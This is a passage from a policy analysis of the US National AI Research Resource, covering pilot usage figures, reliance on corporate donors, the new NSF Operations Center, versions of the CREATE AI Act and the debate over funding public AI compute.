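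Antypas's 2025 talk reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, the closest available figures to an acceptance rate. They suggest that reviewers approved somewhat more than half, though some requests may still have been waiting for a decision. The approval rate also understates how stretched the pilot was, because a project that received a tenth of the hours requested would still count as approved.

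### What 800 projects can show

The NSF's own counts have grown. It reported more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states after 18 months, and in September 2026 it announced that the pilot had supported over 800 projects, with more than 25 private-sector partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The 800 and 900 totals differ partly because the first counts projects and the second counts teams and educators.

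The pilot had users in every state, but one project per state would be enough for that, so the shares of requests by type of institution are more useful for describing its users. According to figures OpenMined took from the annual meeting's report, 69 per cent of the requests came from R1 universities, the official category for those that do the most research, 22 per cent from other universities and colleges, and 5 per cent from non-profits. The pilot was clearly reaching beyond the big research universities, but they still made most of the requests. The R1 category also includes many public universities that are far from rich, so these shares don't show how much of the computing went to institutions that already had plenty.

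A count of projects gives the same weight to $16,000 of credits and a 40-GPU cluster. It also doesn't show whether the research would have happened without the pilot. Some teams would have found other machines or run a smaller study, as Wei and colleagues could have done for part of theirs. Others, like the MIST team, combined several sources of computing, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the result.

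The NSF has suggested that the Operations Center track users, patents, start-up companies and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge the NAIRR. All of these would rise as the programme grew, even if it didn't change what researchers did. The NSF could learn more by comparing applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed, and checking what each group had published two years later.

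CSET's estimate is independent but covers only the supply of compute, not users' experience. EDUCAUSE's *At the Intersection of AI and High-Performance Computing* (2025), a conference session notice, mentions early evaluations in which researchers struggled to schedule jobs, install software and get help at their own institutions, problems that affect newcomers most.

### Depending on donors

By the end of March 2025, 172 projects were using company resources and 266 were using federal agency resources, with some using both. Antypas called the partnership "VERY advantageous", and it gave academics things no agency could have supplied, such as access to the leading commercial models. The companies also mostly donated their computing to the pilot, which weakens the critics' objection about paying rent to cloud companies for years.

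But donors can stop providing resources. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed the clouds of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) still listed them as paused four months later. Nvidia's cloud had been the largest single donation. Researchers can't plan a three-year project around a resource that may not be available next term.

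Donors can also choose the research subject. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in credits through "Deep Partnerships", a separate route for projects that work closely with a company. According to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, the credits were for drug discovery, new materials and chip design. These subjects are worthwhile but also commercially attractive, and the case for public compute was partly that companies neglect subjects with less commercial appeal.

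The arrangement is most awkward for research on the companies themselves. An applicant who wants only government machines can ask to keep her proposal from the private partners. But if she wants donated credits to test a company's closed model for dangerous behaviour, she has to apply to a programme in which that company helps decide who gets its resources. There is no evidence that a donor has blocked such a project, but a researcher might well choose a less contentious topic.

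### The Operations Center

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run the new NSF NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The NSF is paying $35 million over five years. The Operations Center will coordinate the resource providers, replace the pilot's website with a single national portal, train and support users, and set up a forum for their feedback. It will also plan how to take over jobs that separate teams now do, such as managing applications. It may not use the award to buy or run the computers that researchers use, or to hold competitions for new ones.

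The NSF will review the Operations Center's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five. It has committed to five years at most, if the money is available, and only Congress could make the resource permanent by law. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the grant-writing company Granted AI, therefore overstates the change.

Two related programmes have more money. In July 2026 the NSF announced $83 million in awards for data systems that researchers can use alongside AI computing. In August it announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and charities will work together to expand access to compute and train people to use it. Granted AI expects about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each over five years, with no more than one per state or region. Proposals were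 due in November, so no hub is running yet.

The NSF has now adopted many of the Task Force's cheaper ideas and few of its expensive ones:

| Feature | Task Force's plan, 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | NSF office and a steering committee of agencies | Much the same |
| Operator | Independent body, $55–65 million a year | San Diego with Texas, $7 million a year |
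| New machines | $750 million of resources every two years | No dedicated fund; existing machines, some upgrades and donations |
| Largest machine | One able to train a trillion-parameter model | None reserved for the NAIRR |
| Access | Single portal; agency quotas and direct applications | Portal under development; direct applications |
| Small requests | Answer within two weeks | Answer within two weeks |
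| Sensitive data | NAIRR-Secure | Trials led by the health and energy agencies |
| Users' voice | Advisory committee | Forum with an elected chair |
| Ethics | Advisory board | Not among the Operations Center's listed duties |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million a year | Optional |

The operator's budget is about a ninth of what the Task Force wanted, although the NSF still pays separately for the pilot's existing teams. Even if all the money for the Operations Center, the hubs and the data awards counted towards the NAIRR and was spread over five years, it would come to about $44 million a year, a tenth of the average annual budget the Task Force proposed. The Task Force's design risked producing a portal that offers access to few computers, and the result is close to that.

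The main hope for more capacity is a separate NSF project, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas. The NSF has put about $457 million into it and expects it to open in fiscal year 2027 with the largest supercomputer at any American university. Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas centre, says it will supply the computing that NAIRR users need for large projects. NAIRR users will have to share the facility with other American scientists.

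## The CREATE AI Act and the dispute over permanent funding

The NSF has committed to funding the Operations Center for at most five years. Since July 2023, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives has tried to give the NAIRR a firmer basis in law through the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act, or CREATE AI Act. Committees have approved the bill three times, but no version authorises any money.

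### Three approvals and no floor vote

Senators Heinrich, Young, Booker and Rounds, two from each party, introduced the first version of the CREATE AI Act six months after the Task Force published its plan. Representative Anna Eshoo, a sponsor of the 2020 Task Force bill, introduced a companion bill in the House, according to Senator Booker's office. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) reports that the House bill had 69 sponsors and endorsements from OpenAI, Google and IBM. The committee approved an amended text by voice vote on 11 September 2024.

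The Senate Commerce Committee had taken up its own version that July. But according to GovInfo, the government's legislative archive, the committee did not report it to the full Senate until 17 December, less than three weeks before that Congress ended. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors had to start again.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 2385 in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved a rewritten version 15 months later, on 25 June 2026, by 29 votes to 0, after adding a requirement that NAIRR resources work with one another. That was still the bill's latest action on 2 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Young introduced a new Senate version, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026 with the same three colleagues, but it had not moved beyond its introduction by mid-June. Both bills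 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Hardly anybody in Congress publicly opposes the NAIRR, but small science bills rarely get their own vote. The Computing Research Association, which represents academic computer scientists, predicted in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill would have to pass as part of a larger package. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted such a package in June 2026. It would establish the NAIRR but also override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Members who want to keep those state laws would then have a reason to vote against the bill that establishes the NAIRR.

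### What the bills would create

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (S. 4441, 2026) would give the NSF's director a year to establish the NAIRR. A management office inside the NSF would draw up the NAIRR's budget, write its rules and coordinate what others contribute. The office could delegate daily operations to one or more outside organisations chosen through a competition.

The bill would open the NAIRR to much the same users as the pilot, from university students to researchers at small businesses that have received federal money, and the heads of the NSF and OSTP could admit other organisations. Nobody working for or acting on behalf of the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could use it. The office could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier. The size of that tier would depend on the funds available, so the office could charge for almost everything if it had little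 money.

Under S. 4441, the NAIRR would "connect" researchers to resources that federal agencies, states or non-governmental bodies provide. The office could acquire new resources, but the bill sets no minimum amount of compute, so a portal offering time on a few borrowed machines would comply. The bill would therefore make permanent roughly what the NSF already has.

The House text is weaker in one respect. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the NSF's director would establish the NAIRR only if the director found the pilot successful. The text gives no test of success and no deadline, so a director who disliked the programme could decline to make the finding. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024) had the same condition and also made the NAIRR depend on available appropriations.

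The House text also has a much broader foreign exclusion, which bars any organisation that operates "within a foreign country of concern", a category that includes China. New York University has a campus in Shanghai and Duke University has one in Kunshan, both run with Chinese partners. On a literal reading, the clause could shut out every researcher at both universities. The committee probably didn't intend that, and lawyers could argue that the Chinese campuses are separate institutions. The Senate's rule avoids the problem because it applies to individuals.

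The largest change since 2023 concerns safety. The original bill, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), listed safe and trustworthy AI among the NAIRR's purposes, along with the testing and evaluation of AI systems. It reserved a "significant percentage" of each year's compute for projects mainly about safety, ethics, privacy, civil rights and similar subjects. Those projects would also have had priority whenever demand exceeded supply, and in practice it always would have. Neither 2026 text reserves any compute for them.

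| Feature | 2023 bill | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Within a year | Within a year | Once the NSF's director finds the pilot successful |
| Sum authorised | None | None | None |
| Oversight | NSF office and a committee of agencies | NSF office and an advisory committee | NSF director, with an existing committee of agencies |
| Outside operator | Required | Optional | Optional |
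| Compute for safety and ethics | "Significant percentage" | No reserved share | No reserved share |
| Foreign exclusion | People working for certain governments | People working for certain governments | Organisations operating in certain countries |
| Independent evaluation | Periodic | Not required | Not required |

### Where the money would come from

The sponsors of the 2023 bill left out the $440 million a year that the Task Force had wanted Congress to authorise. *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a fact sheet from Senator Heinrich's office, explains that the NSF would pay for the NAIRR from the $1 billion a year that Congress had already authorised for the agency's AI work. But the NSF received only $700 million for AI research in fiscal year 2023, according to the same fact sheet. The Task Force's figure would have taken almost two-thirds of that, leaving much less for the grants that pay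 researchers to use the computers. The $1 billion-a-year authorisation also ended with fiscal year 2025.

By 2025 the sponsors were presenting the lack of new money as an advantage. They said that donated computing, data and models would let the NAIRR succeed "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". This worried CRA, although its members would be among the main users. The association warned that if Congress provided no money, the NSF would have to take it from other programmes, and that donations were unlikely to fill the gap. It questioned whether running the NAIRR without federal support was prudent. CRA attributed the bill's lack of a funding figure to the 2025 budget climate, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 bill had no figure either.

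The House committee named figures for other programmes. On the day it approved the CREATE AI Act, it also approved $20 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office calculated that a third bill approved that day would authorise $1.1 billion a year for AI education at the NSF. The NAIRR's supporters have never obtained a named figure, which would at least give the committees that write spending laws a target.

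The NAIRR has received far less. The pilot started in fiscal year 2024 without an appropriation of its own. President Biden's 2025 budget request included $30 million for its second year, but Congress funded the government that year through a stopgap law instead of the usual detailed bills. The Atlantic Council's brief puts the NAIRR's 2026 funding at about $30 million. President Trump had asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget that year from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead provided about $8.75 billion, of which the NAIRR's share is roughly a third of 1 per cent.

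The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits this pattern. It recommended a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run the NAIRR, and more partnerships through which technology companies would share computing, models and data with researchers. It also proposed improving the financial markets for compute, so that universities and start-ups could buy computing time without signing long contracts. The plan did not request a specific amount for the NAIRR, but the Operations Center's $7 million a year is consistent with a lean organisation.

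### What supporters and sceptics say

In support of the bill, Obernolte argues that as computing costs rise, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, presents the bill as a way to lower barriers to entry in AI research and development. The effect on competition would be indirect at best, because the only eligible businesses are small ones with federal funding.

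Comparing the handful of AI chips in a typical university laboratory with the larger number available through the NAIRR gives supporters of wider participation a good case. The senators' fact sheet argues the point badly. It states that a researcher with only a laptop would need thousands of years to match the AI behind Siri and Alexa, but many tasks are impractical on a laptop.

Training students is the NAIRR's cheapest aim, and cost does not seem a serious objection to it. The 136 chips that the NSF added in San Diego cost about $39,000 each, including storage and two years of operation, or about $2.20 an hour if they are in constant use. At that price, a course in which 150 students share 3,000 chip-hours costs about $6,700, or $45 a student. The NAIRR's present budget could pay for more than 4,000 such courses a year if it were spent on nothing else.

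The supporters' most important argument is that the NAIRR would help independent researchers scrutinize AI, but this is the aim the current bills do least to advance. A researcher who wants to know whether a company's model behaves dangerously needs access to the model, often including its internal workings, which free computing time does not provide. The 2023 bill would at least have required the NAIRR to offer "structured access" to AI models through software and to reserve a share of compute for this research. The 2026 versions list models among the NAIRR's resources, but companies would decide which models to contribute and on what terms. Obernolte told the committee that the NAIRR would help researchers "develop safe and trustworthy AI". His bill requires safety training for users and a review of the NAIRR's own resources, but safety researchers would compete for compute with everyone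 else.

Microsoft, Anthropic, IBM and the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which now helps to run the NAIRR, endorsed the Senate's 2023 bill. All of them could gain customers, recruits, goodwill or contracts from it. That doesn't make the bill a bad one, but their support is weak evidence that the public would get good value.

Permanent funding would let the NAIRR replace its equipment as it ages. Sceptics object that AI chips go out of date within a few years, so the government would be paying for obsolete hardware. This is a strong argument against building one large machine and declaring the problem solved, but a weak one against funding regular replacements. The Task Force had planned to buy a third of the system new every two years. The pilot had no fund for replacements, and it lost most of its computing capacity when the Department of Energy retired Summit. Because chips age, the cost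 will recur indefinitely. A government that wants useful public compute in 2035 will have to keep buying it until then, and donations and spare time on other people's machines are a bad way to do that.

### Is any affordable scale large enough?

The harder objection is that the government would spend too little to matter. In November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, about $1.27 billion a day, Nvidia takes in the equivalent of the Task Force's six-year budget of $2.6 billion in two days and the NAIRR's current $30 million a year in 34 minutes.

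These numbers show that public compute will not restore the balance between universities and industry. It could still be useful, because Nvidia's sales measure worldwide demand for AI, while a professor needs only enough computing for her experiment. At the San Diego price, the $375 million a year that the Task Force wanted for resource providers would buy about 9,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips every year if all of it were spent on computing. That is a small fraction of what Meta alone planned to buy in 2024, but seven times the 1,360 or so on the pilot's federal systems in September 2025.

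Whether that is enough depends on the research. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. The pilot's 1,360 chips would need more than two and a half years to repeat that run, even if nobody else used them. The 9,600 chips from a single year of the Task Force's budget would need about four and a half months. The full plan could therefore have let universities train a near-frontier model of 2024, but only by displacing almost all other research, and by late 2026 companies had moved well beyond that level. Researchers whose questions can only be answered by training a model at the current frontier will have to work with a company or wait for a far larger public budget.

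Few academics have such a question. Developers publish the parameters of many capable models, so researchers can study how those models work, or adapt them to medicine and chemistry, without paying for the original training. They can test commercial models for bias or dangerous behaviour with a few thousand dollars of credits, and teaching needs even less.

The Hubble study of memorisation was too big for most university laboratories but would have been trivial for a large company. Public compute can change what researchers are able to find out from projects of this size, and a budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars would support many of them at once. It would still be uncertain whether some of their results, like Hubble's, hold at commercial scale, and no version of the NAIRR that Congress is considering would let researchers test them at that scale.

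The case for permanent funding well above $30 million a year is reasonable, as long as supporters stop promising to keep universities at the frontier. It would be stronger if the money were new. Paying for more NAIRR computers out of NSF research grants could easily reduce the number of people able to use them.

### Three other ways to provide compute

The Department of Energy has more to spend and different priorities. President Trump launched its Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, using the department's supercomputers and data. The next month the department announced more than $320 million of investments in the mission, over ten times the NAIRR's annual funding. It has also announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. The mission may be more useful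 than the NAIRR to a university physicist with partners at a national laboratory. A sociologist who wants to study chatbots has much less reason to expect computing time from it, because it focuses on science, energy and national security.

States can act without waiting for Congress. New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities with a shared computing centre in Buffalo, has more than $500 million in public and private commitments. That is over 16 times the NAIRR's present annual funding, and researchers outside the state get little from it. In 2025 California created a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and asked for a plan by 1 January 2027, but the legislature still has to fund the cluster. If only the richest states build their own systems, the compute divide will widen in states such as Mississippi even as it narrows in New York, which is a good argument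 for a national programme.

Britain offers the closest comparison, since its AI Research Resource also gives academics free time on public machines. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. It cost £225 million (about $300 million), equal to ten years of the NAIRR's current budget. It has four times as many modern chips as the pilot's federal systems offered American researchers in September 2025, and British AI researchers get priority in using them.

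The senators' fact sheet had cited Britain's $1.1 billion supercomputing plans as a reason for Congress to hurry. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects because its predecessor had announced them without setting aside the money. The projects included £500 million for the AI Research Resource and an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers revived the Edinburgh supercomputer the following June, with up to £750 million.
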